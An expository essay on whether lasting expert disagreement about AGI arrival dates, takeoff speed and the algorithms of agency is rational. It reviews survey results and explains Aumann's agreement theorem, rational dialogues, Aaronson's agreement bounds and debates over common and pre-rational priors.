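# Is persistent expert disagreement about advanced AI rational? Arrival dates, takeoff speed and the algorithms of agency

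## What do experts on advanced AI disagree about, and by how much?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly whatever a capable human mind can do. Experts have argued for decades about when it will arrive. Some now expect it within a few years, others around the middle of the century or later, and a few think nobody will ever build it. These people read the same papers and use the same systems, and many of them have heard each other's arguments many times. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have theories about when such lasting disagreement is reasonable and when it shows that somebody has made a mistake. To apply those theories, we need to identify exactly what the experts disagree on, because a good part of the apparent dispute comes from people answering different questions.

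Experts disagree about three main questions. The first is when advanced AI will arrive. A person's *timeline* is their probability distribution over the date when some defined level of AI arrives, though people often quote only its midpoint. The second is *takeoff speed*, which means how fast AI capability, or its effect on the world, grows once AI reaches roughly human level. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement might speed up the next. Experts disagree widely about whether that loop would produce decades of progress in a few years or run into a shortage of computing hardware. The third is which algorithms make a system an agent, something that pursues goals through long and varied work. People who hold the *scaling view* think current methods are enough to build human-level agents, given more computing power, data and engineering, while those who hold the *new-paradigm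 view* think such agents need algorithms that current systems lack.

A small online poll by Cybernews from October 2026 touched on arrival dates, takeoff speed and algorithms. It surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training. By that definition, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Asked about AI that improves itself with little human help, 26.2% said it exists now, while 35% put it three to 25 years away. A further question found that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental discovery, while 19.4% thought current methods sufficient.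 With 103 answers, the sampling error alone approaches ten percentage points, so the exact shares mean little, but the range of views from "already here" to "never" is harder to attribute to chance.

### Who counts as an expert

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, points out that no expert has a track record in predicting AGI itself. Every claim to expertise therefore rests on some related skill, and which skill matters depends on the question.

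The largest body of opinion on arrival dates comes from machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times since 2016, most recently for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied. The answers date from December 2024 but were published only in September 2026. These researchers understand the technology, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, rightly points out that a specialist in one type of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the field. The sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues.

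Staff at those companies see new systems before anyone else does, but they have also chosen to work there. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of the AI company Anthropic with American adults and found that 91% of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. The staff poll had 1,334 respondents, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, so a small sample does not explain the gap. The poll cannot show whether the gap reflects better information or a self-selected workforce.

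*Superforecasters*, who earned the title by forecasting political events unusually accurately, know a lot about prediction but little about neural networks. The Forecasting Research Institute includes them in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), alongside AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, much longer than people spend on most polls. Skill at forecasting elections and wars over a year or two may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

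Economists' views matter most on takeoff speed, because that dispute is largely about what happens to growth when one input becomes abundant and others stay scarce. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which economists, technology workers and professional forecasters expected significant advances by 2030. Under the fastest scenarios, economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. But AI researchers know things about the bottlenecks in AI research that economists don't, and they are divided too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, then AI development itself, but they disagreed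 about what would happen next. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading laboratories, so the choice of whom to survey can partly determine the result.

Machine-learning researchers again have the best claim to expertise on the algorithms of agency, though cognitive scientists study the only general intelligence anyone has examined at length. No institution settles disputes between these groups. Climate science, by contrast, has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose working groups debate until they agree on a common text and record dissent. Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI policy had no comparable process, and the same seems true of AI forecasting.

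### Priors, odds and medians

We can use a few terms from probability theory to say how far apart two experts are. Suppose that, before looking at this year's results, Ana gives a 50% probability to the claim that AGI will arrive by 2035, and Ben gives it 10%. These are their *priors*, the probabilities they hold before considering a particular body of evidence. We can restate them as *odds*, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ana's odds are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9.

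Now an AI system completes a month-long research project without help. Ana and Ben both judge that this was three times as probable if AGI is coming by 2035 as it was if AGI is not. That number, three, is the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds that they should hold afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Ana's odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and Ben's become 3 to 9, or 25%. These new probabilities are their *posteriors*. Both odds have tripled, but the gap between the probabilities has grown from 40 percentage points to 50. Ana's odds are still nine times Ben's. A second result of the same strength would take them to 90% and 50%. If they keep agreeing about what each result is worth, and the results keep pointing the same way, both will end up near certainty and the gap in percentage points will close, but that can take a long time.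 The disagreement is worse if Ben thinks the research project was just as probable either way. His likelihood ratio is then one, he stays at 10%, and the two of them disagree about the meaning of the evidence as well as about the starting point.

The *median* of one person's timeline is the year by which that person gives even odds that advanced AI will have arrived. A group's median is the middle answer when its members' answers to a question are put in order. Newspapers usually report the median of the members' medians, a single year that doesn't show how unsure each member is or how much the members disagree.

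### The dates, and what they are dates of

The LEAP figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from April and May 2026. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions. Each date is the one by which the group gives a 50% chance, except for the laboratory leaders, who tend to name a period without giving a probability.

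| Who answered, and when | What has to arrive | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
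| Machine-learning researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Machine-learning researchers, December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 | Portfolio |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Some laboratory leaders, early 2026 | AGI, without an agreed definition | About 2027 to 2030 | Sarma and colleagues |

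The LEAP dates assume that AGI will exist before 2100, a condition that summaries often drop. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and 2050 is the midpoint only of the cases in which it happens. The typical expert therefore gives AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40% (half of 80%), and a straight line between the published points reaches even odds only in the late 2050s. This is rough, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers, but it puts the panel further from the laboratories' forecasts than the headline date does. The dates are also for when more than half of LEAP's own members would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

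Leaders of AI laboratories have given dates for vague targets. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Two people could watch the same system at work and disagree about whether it met that description. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower target. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group said its timelines had become slightly shorter. *AI 2027*, an earlier project involving one of the group's forecasters, gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027, according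 to 80,000 Hours. Such forecasts are not directly comparable with LEAP's 2050 forecast, because a machine could replace programmers and still fail at law or management.

Even technical-sounding terms can mean different things in different surveys. In the polls of 2012 and 2013 that Müller and Bostrom describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, "high-level machine intelligence" meant a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts sets a far higher bar, using the same phrase for machines that beat people at every task.

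Sarma and colleagues divide what experts forecast into stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms use it, and later it changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 may both be right, even if they think they disagree.

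### Every task or every occupation?

The table's most puzzling entries are the two from the AI Impacts survey. Researchers from the same sample gave 2042 as the date for machines that beat people at every task and 2098 for machines that could take over every occupation, 56 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of 69 years in the 2023 survey, where the dates were 2047 and 2116. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says the 2116 date rests on 774 answers.

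The answers seem inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not take over. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, Grace and colleagues themselves observe that reaching the first milestone seems either to imply the second or to suggest that it is close.

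Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when every occupation would become automatable, not when machines would have taken over every occupation, so deployment should not affect the answer. Some respondents may have overlooked the difference. 80,000 Hours suggests that others had in mind a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would want a human to do however good the machines were, or that respondents were not thinking very carefully. One of its figures supports the last explanation. In the 2023 round, the researchers gave about a 25% chance that machines would beat people at every task by the early 2030s, but a 5% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because "every task" includes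 an AI researcher's tasks.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts regards the size of the gap as unexplained, though it thinks differences in definition and wording contribute. The 56-year gap is more than twice the distance between the laboratory leaders and the LEAP experts, so changing a noun in the question shifted the estimates more than changing the people who answered it. Estimates can also depend on whether the question asks for the year in which the chance reaches 50% or for the chance by a given year, although a consistent person would give matching answers. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift estimates by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

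### What remains when the question is fixed

Some, but not all, of the disagreement disappears when everyone answers the same question. On LEAP's long definition of AGI, experts and superforecasters were only three years apart at the median. They were two years apart on an even more concrete question, about when an AI system would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public.

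Older comparisons show more disagreement. 80,000 Hours lists three groups that forecast AGI using the same four-part Metaculus definition. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave it the same chance of arriving by about 2029. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave it that chance by the late 2040s. These estimates span about twenty years, but the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to shorten their estimates. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the forecasts being made at different times.

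A fairer test asks one panel the same question at the same time and compares individual answers. In 2025 LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The question leaves little room for disagreement about what the words mean. In odds, 81% is a little over 4 to 1 and 30% is 3 to 7, so the two groups differed by a factor of about ten or more. Moving someone from 30% to 81% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten, which is more than Ana and Ben got from two successive research breakthroughs. Group medians don't show this spread. AI Impacts also found it among machine-learning researchers, reporting that individuals in its 2023 survey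 "disagreed a lot", with some giving dates within a few years and others dates hundreds of years away.

Fewer studies have measured disagreement about takeoff speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, a factor of about three in the odds. These are again medians, so individual forecasters may well have been further apart.

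Readers can also misunderstand what a fixed question measures. One of LEAP's early items described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and panelists forecast what share of the panel would eventually pick each description as the best match. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 20% for "rapid" because they expect a fifth of the panel to pick it. That answer is a forecast of votes and gives little indication of how probable the panelist thinks rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected to how it had described the answers.

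### Disagreement and uncertainty

The wide ranges in these surveys describe individual uncertainty rather than disagreement between experts. Along with its median of 2050, LEAP published a 25% point of 2039 and a 75% point of 2065. These figures describe the typical expert's own forecast, so the first means that this expert sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, not that a quarter of the experts expect it by then. If every member of the panel had given exactly those three dates, they would not disagree at all, but each would still have 26 years between their 25% and 75% points. Conversely, two people who are each quite certain of a different year disagree completely, even though neither has much uncertainty.

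In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AI that improves itself could bring the date forward, though he says he doesn't know how fast that process would run. A shortage of computing power around 2028, or an obstacle that current methods can't overcome, could push it back. He leaves some probability for the years after 2045, partly because he could be wrong about everything and partly because some smart people hold views on which AGI is that far off. He separately estimates the lag between AI that *could* do those jobs and AI that does even half of them, giving even odds that it lasts less than ten years.

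Alexander and the typical LEAP expert therefore both think that AGI in the early 2040s is entirely possible, and neither would be astonished if it came a decade earlier or later. But they disagree about how likely it is by 2039. Linear interpolation between Alexander's figures gives a chance of about 60%, while the LEAP expert's figures give 25% of 80%, or 20%. Alexander's odds are roughly six times as high, though some of the gap is due to LEAP's stricter definition of AGI.

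## Can rational people who know each other's opinions keep disagreeing?

Experts on AI publish their forecasts, so they usually know roughly what their opponents think, and that ought to affect their own opinions. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, then learns that Ben, whom she considers careful and well informed, puts it at 10%. She has reason to suspect that Ben has seen evidence against it, and Ben can reason about her in the same way. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that under certain conditions, two people who follow this reasoning to the end must arrive at the same probability, even if they never share their evidence.

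Aumann's illustration uses a coin that may be biased. Ana and Ben both start by thinking that every possible bias is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and Ana gets heads while Ben gets tails. By Bayes' rule, Ana now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3, and Ben gives it 1/3. If each knows that the other made exactly one toss, they can reach agreement just by exchanging these two numbers. Ben can work out that Ana saw heads, because she could not have reached 2/3 otherwise, and Ana can work out in the same way that Ben saw tails. Both now know of one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

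Agreement is harder to reach if Ana and Ben don't know how many tosses the other made. Ana's 2/3 could also come from three heads in four tosses. If it does, and Ben's 1/3 comes from one toss, the five tosses together give 4/7, or about 57%. If Ana made one toss and Ben made ten, with three heads, the eleven tosses together give 5/13, or about 38%. Someone who doesn't know how much evidence the other person has may reasonably give more weight to their own number, so one exchange may not produce agreement. But each revised number gives more information about what the other person saw, and Aumann's theorem implies that the revisions will continue until the two numbers are equal.

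### The theorem and its proof

In Aumann's model, a *state of the world* is a complete description of everything relevant, including what each person has learned. Both people begin with the same probability for every state, which is the common prior. Each person then has an *information partition*, a division of the states into separate cells. Ana can tell which of her cells contains the true state, but she can't tell the states inside that cell apart. Her posterior for an event A is therefore

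q₁ = prior probability of (A and her cell) ÷ prior probability of her cell

and Ben's posterior, q₂, comes from his cell in the same way. Something is common knowledge if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann's theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for A are common knowledge, then q₁ = q₂.

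To prove it, we start with the cell Ana is in and add every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, because for all Ana knows, Ben could be in any of them. We then add every cell of Ana's that overlaps those, and continue until there is nothing left to add. Whatever is common knowledge must hold at every state in the resulting block.

Since Ana's posterior is common knowledge, it is q₁ in each of her cells inside the block. Her cells make up the whole block, so the probability of A in the block is an average of values that all equal q₁, and is therefore q₁ too. Ben's cells also make up the whole block, so the same argument gives q₂. Under a single prior, A can have only one probability in the block, so q₁ = q₂. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial once the framework was in place.

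### A conversation about nine cards

The theorem applies to opinions that are already common knowledge, but it doesn't explain how they become so. The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis answered this in 1982. They proved that if two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current probabilities, and there are finitely many states, both will eventually stop changing their minds, and they will then agree. They recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they first read Aumann's paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

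A small example shows how this happens. Someone draws a card at random from nine numbered 1 to 9, and Ana and Ben want to know the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ana learns only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. Ben learns only which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. Both know these rules. The card drawn is number 1.

| Speaker | Cards the speaker thinks possible | Announcement | Cards the announcement rules out |
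|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5, 6 |
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | None |

Ben changes his mind after Ana's second announcement, even though it is the same as her first. Suppose the card had been 4. Ana's group would then have been 4–6, and she would still have begun by saying 1/3. But on hearing Ben say 1/2, she would have realised that his group was 1–4, since with 5 or 6 he would have said 0. Only card 4 is in both groups, so she would have become certain. Instead she repeated 1/3, so Ben rules out 4, and with three cards left he moves to 1/3.

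Ana and Ben disagreed even though each knew the other's opinion before either had spoken. Every card that Ana thought possible would have put Ben in the group 1–4, so she knew that he was at 1/2. Ben knew that she was at 1/3, because she would be at 1/3 with either 1–3 or 4–6. The theorem still holds because it requires their opinions to be common knowledge, and Ben could not be sure that Ana knew his. If her group had been 4–6, she would have thought he might be at 0. Aumann's paper includes a smaller example of the same kind, with four states.

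In this process, Ana and Ben treat each other's numbers as evidence about what the other must have seen. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of the 1982 result, rightly rejects the picture people sometimes have of haggling, in which Ana says 50%, Ben says 10% and they settle on something in between. Because the numbers serve as evidence, Ben can learn from Ana's refusal to move only if he trusts that she listened to him and worked out what his number implied. In an ordinary argument, he might well conclude that she was being stubborn and learn nothing.

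The conversation can also go on for a long time with no sign of progress. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which one person repeats one number and the other repeats a different one, for as many rounds as you like, before they suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* they proved that any finite sequence of announcements could begin a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, unless someone announces 0 or 1 and the other doesn't immediately agree. So a record of two AI experts contradicting each other for ten years could not, on its own, prove that either was irrational. But the proof works by inventing private information to fit the record, so it shows that such a conversation is possible without showing how probable it is.

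### How long do they have to talk?

If agreement could take millions of rounds, experts would have an easy excuse for disagreeing, because nobody has time for that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), began by suspecting that this was the explanation, and found that it mostly wasn't. Suppose we want two people's probabilities to end up within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ according to their common prior. Aaronson proved that they need at most

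1 ÷ (δ × ε²)

announcements. To be within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%, they need at most 64. To be within 10 points with a probability of 90%, they need at most 1,000. The formula has no term for how much either of them knows, so the limit is the same for two people who have each read ten thousand papers as for two who have each read one.

The reason is that people who still disagree have a lot to learn from each other. While they are likely to be more than ε apart, each announcement is likely to shift the listener's estimate by more than ε. They can't predict the direction of their own future shifts, a result Aaronson takes from the economist Robin Hanson. Because an estimate must stay between 0 and 1, it can't keep making large, unpredictable shifts for long. Aaronson makes this precise by tracking the average square of the estimates. Each announcement raises this average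 by more than δ × ε² until the target is met. The average can't exceed 1, so there can't be more than 1/(δ × ε²) announcements before the target is met.

Ana and Ben don't need to exchange exact probabilities either. Aaronson imagines an onlooker who shares their prior and hears everything they say, but has no private information. Ana and Ben need only say whether their own estimates are well above, well below or close to the onlooker's. The guaranteed limit on the number of messages is then much larger, but it still doesn't depend on how much they know. He also extended the result to groups whose members talk only to some of the others, provided that information can eventually travel from anyone to anyone. The limit then increases with the number of people and with the square of the longest chain of intermediaries between them.

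The same formula implies that, before they start talking, Ana and Ben should give a probability of less than 1/16 to staying more than 40 percentage points apart through 100 announcements. They could be in one of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's contrived cases, but they should not expect to be.

AI experts publish forecasts and argue about the reasons, but they rarely seem to answer an opponent's probability with a revised one of their own, let alone 64 times. If the time needed to talk were the only obstacle, two of them could reach agreement in an afternoon.

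The time needed to think is a better excuse for continued disagreement than the time needed to talk. To make a single announcement, Ana has to average over every state of the world she considers possible. If the relevant facts amount to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 states, and no computer could go through them all. Aaronson showed how to imitate the conversation by random sampling. The work then no longer depends on the number of facts, but it grows exponentially with 1 ÷ (δ³ × ε⁶). Even for the undemanding target of 25 points and 75%, that expression is about 262,000, which makes the number of steps far too large for any computer. Aaronson admits that the procedure isn't practical, though he expected others to improve it. His general conclusion that complexity is no major barrier to agreement is therefore convincing about the amount of talking required,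 but less convincing about the amount of computation.

### Agreeing and being right

Ana and Ben ended their conversation about the cards agreeing that there was a 1/3 chance of a 3 or a 4, but the card was a 1. They made no mistake, since neither had any way of ruling out the 3. But people can also agree while overlooking something they could have worked out together. In an example from *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Alice and Bob each roll a die in secret and consider the probability that they rolled the same number. Each says 1/6, whatever they rolled. Their agreement is common knowledge, and exchanging probabilities will never get them any further. If they told each other what they had rolled, they would know for certain whether the numbers matched.

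Another of the review's examples shows that two people who already agree may both need to revise their opinions. A coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Once they have compared opinions, they should be about 94% sure. They should be 99% sure if they knew that they had seen different tosses, but only 90% sure if they knew that they had seen the same one. Similarly, if two AI researchers are both confident of AGI by 2035, how far their agreement should strengthen their confidence depends on whether they reached it from separate evidence or from the same few results.

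The parties' prior may also be wrong. Aaronson measures the chance of agreement by that prior, and he points out that it could give the true state a tiny probability. Ana and Ben could then quickly agree on something false. If every expert agreed that AGI would arrive in 2040, we could infer that they had similar assumptions and had probably learned from each other, but they could still all be wrong.

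### Which conditions do AI forecasters fail to meet?

For the theorem to apply to a real argument, Ana and Ben must have a common prior, update by Bayes' rule and report their probabilities honestly. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. In practice, opinions become common knowledge through honest reporting, though honesty isn't part of the mathematics. Aumann writes that the two people tell each other their posteriors "and trust each other".

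Bayesian updating is the easiest condition to doubt. Bayes' rule requires coherent starting probabilities, but the AI Impacts respondents' 2023 forecasts for "every task" and for an AI researcher's job were inconsistent with each other. Aumann himself mentioned the systematic biases documented by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and Tversky's private suggestion that people disregard information they find unpleasant.

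The model also requires people to be able to list in advance everything they might learn. In *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, a survey of this research, Koessler (2000) warns that this makes sense only in a "small world" where nothing unforeseen can happen. This requirement might suit an insurer dealing with familiar risks, but someone who forecasts AI decades ahead can't list every algorithm somebody might invent. Parts of the model can be relaxed. *Contra Common Knowledge* cites a proof by the economist Dov Samet that the theorem survives even if people don't always know what they don't know, as long as they are right about whatever they do know and know that they know it.

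Honesty is harder to assess from outside, and experts may have reasons to slant what they say in public. Secrecy excuses less disagreement than it seems to, because a laboratory employee who can't describe an unreleased system can often still state a probability. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But the employee may prefer to say nothing, and Koessler finds the models of dialogue unsatisfactory because the people in them have to announce what they think.

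Experts' forecasts are almost certainly not common knowledge among them. Two experts who give different dates for "AGI" often mean different things by it. When they do, they haven't given probabilities for the same event, and the theorem doesn't apply. When they mean the same thing, each would still need to know that the other had taken in their number, reasoned correctly from it and expected them to have done the same. Reading someone's forecast in a survey report doesn't establish any of that. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that whatever makes it hard for people to share their data can also make it hard for their honest estimates to become common knowledge.

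If this condition fails, two people can keep disagreeing even when neither has made a mistake. Ana and Ben may share a prior, reason perfectly and tell the truth, but if each suspects the other of wishful thinking, neither will treat the other's number as good evidence or change their own much. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of errors.

Koessler describes a 1983 result by James Sebenius and Geanakoplos about two people who share a prior, care only about their expected winnings and keep telling each other whether they still want to bet. One of them will eventually refuse, because the other's willingness to bet is evidence that the bet is a bad one to take. It can't be common knowledge that both expect to win. So if two AI experts agree on precise terms, bet on an arrival date and both remain confident of winning, they can't be meeting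 all of these conditions.

The same goes for any lasting disagreement that both sides openly acknowledge. If it is common knowledge between Ana and Ben that she gives an event 50% and he gives it 10%, then at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false. Irrationality would explain the disagreement, but so would dishonesty, mistrust or different priors, and the theorem doesn't show which explanation is right. Ana and Ben could narrow it down by sharing all their evidence as well as their probabilities. Neither would then have to trust the other's probability as a sign of evidence they hadn't seen. If they still disagreed, and both had reasoned correctly, they must have had different priors.

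## Can rational people start from different assumptions?

Suppose Ana and Ben have shared all their evidence and reasoned correctly, but Ana still gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance and Ben still gives it 10%. Whether both of them are rational depends on whether two rational people can have different priors. Most economists and game theorists build their models on the common prior assumption, which is that rational people have the same prior.

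Bayes' rule can't settle whether rational people can start from different assumptions, because it specifies how to revise a probability but not what the initial probability should be. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, admitted that the common prior was the one part of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach, and defended it on other grounds.

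### Are priors like tastes?

Economists let people's tastes differ without asking for a justification, but they don't treat probabilities the same way. Aumann's explanation was that probabilities, unlike tastes, can be biased. We criticise people for wishful thinking when they let their preferences affect their judgment. We also ask experts how likely something is, though it would be silly to ask them what we should enjoy. Aumann concluded that people with different information may reasonably give different probabilities, but that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for doing so.

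This argument shows that some probabilities are better than others, but not that exactly one is best. Two doctors could both be free of wishful thinking and still disagree about an unfamiliar disease.

Aumann also worried about what a theory loses without common priors. He described a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses, and showed that players with different priors could each expect to win three units. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, point out more generally that models with different priors put almost no restriction on how one person's beliefs relate to another's. If we can give Ana and Ben any priors we like, we can account for any disagreement between them, so saying that they have different priors explains very little until we know why.

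People's priors can be close without being identical. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, measures how far a group is from having a common prior and proves that this distance limits how much its members can openly disagree. If the distance is 0.1 and the most anyone can win or lose on a bet is $100, it can't be common knowledge that each side expects to gain more than $10. Ana and Ben could openly disagree by 40 percentage points only if their priors were more than 0.1 apart.

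The economist Stephen Morris took up the same question in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016) reports that Morris found most justifications for the assumption to be pragmatic. Economists feared, for example, that they could explain anything if they were free to choose priors. Hédoin replies that the same is true of tastes, which economists already choose freely. Hédoin is right that convenience is a weak defence here, because the usefulness of common priors to economists gives Ben no reason to think that his own prior is wrong.

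Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that it was unclear what a prior is. It could be what people believed at some real moment before they received any private information. But Ana and Ben were never together at such a moment, and even if they had been, they might have believed different things. Or it could be a mathematical device for summarising what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. In that case, Gul argued, an assumption about the prior has no clear meaning.

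Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier moment could be hypothetical. As Hédoin explains, Aumann proved that people must have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and always give the same probabilities when they have the same information. Hédoin calls this defence tautological, because its second condition is what the critics deny. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* treats as typical Aumann's remark that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". The remark has the same problem, because it states the assumption without supporting it.

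Hédoin also doubts that rationality could determine a single correct prior for social events. People might agree on the odds of a lottery, but the probability of a social event depends on what other people believe, which in turn depends on what they believe about each other. AGI's arrival is partly a social event, because it depends on how much investors spend, and they spend more if they expect AGI soon.

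### Where did the prior come from?

Hanson tried to get to common priors without assuming that the same information always supports the same opinion. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers what a person must believe about the source of her prior if she is to keep it. Someone who is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that experimenters altered her brain to give her odd beliefs, should probably stop believing it. Hanson extends this thought to ordinary priors, in three steps:

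1. Ana can have beliefs about how she and Ben got their priors. She might think, for instance, that optimism is partly genetic and that each of them had an even chance of inheriting it.
2. We can therefore imagine what she would have believed before finding out which priors she and Ben would get. Hanson calls this her *pre-prior*. It need not be the same as Ben's.
3. If Ana is consistent, her actual prior is what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. Hanson calls this condition *pre-rationality*.

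For any event E, pre-rationality requires that

Ana's pre-prior probability of E, given everyone's priors = Ana's prior probability of E

Pre-rationality is a demanding condition. Suppose Ana believes that a coin toss decided her and Ben's priors for AGI by 2035. Heads gave her 50% and Ben 10%, and tails would have swapped these numbers. Pre-rationality requires her pre-prior to give AGI a 50% chance if the coin landed heads and a 10% chance if it landed tails, but she knows that the coin has nothing to do with AI. If swapping two people's priors would make no difference to how likely an event is, pre-rationality requires their priors for that event to be equal.

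So if Ana keeps a different prior from Ben's, she must believe that whatever gave it to her had a special connection with the truth. She must also believe that, once we know her prior, Ben's gives us no further information about AGI. Hanson thinks ordinary science rarely supports such beliefs. Siblings inherit genes for optimism, if such genes exist, at random, and those who will live in better times are no more likely to get them. Similarly, children who copy the adults around them have little reason to think they happened to copy the most accurate ones.

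We can apply this to experts by supposing that Ben traces his prior to his training in economics and Ana traces hers to machine learning. Much of what they learned is information they can share. He knows how slowly factories adopted electricity, and she knows how larger neural networks have performed compared with smaller ones. Hanson doesn't count such information as part of a prior. Without it, they still differ in what they tend to expect, since Ben expects bottlenecks and Ana expects engineers to find ways round them.

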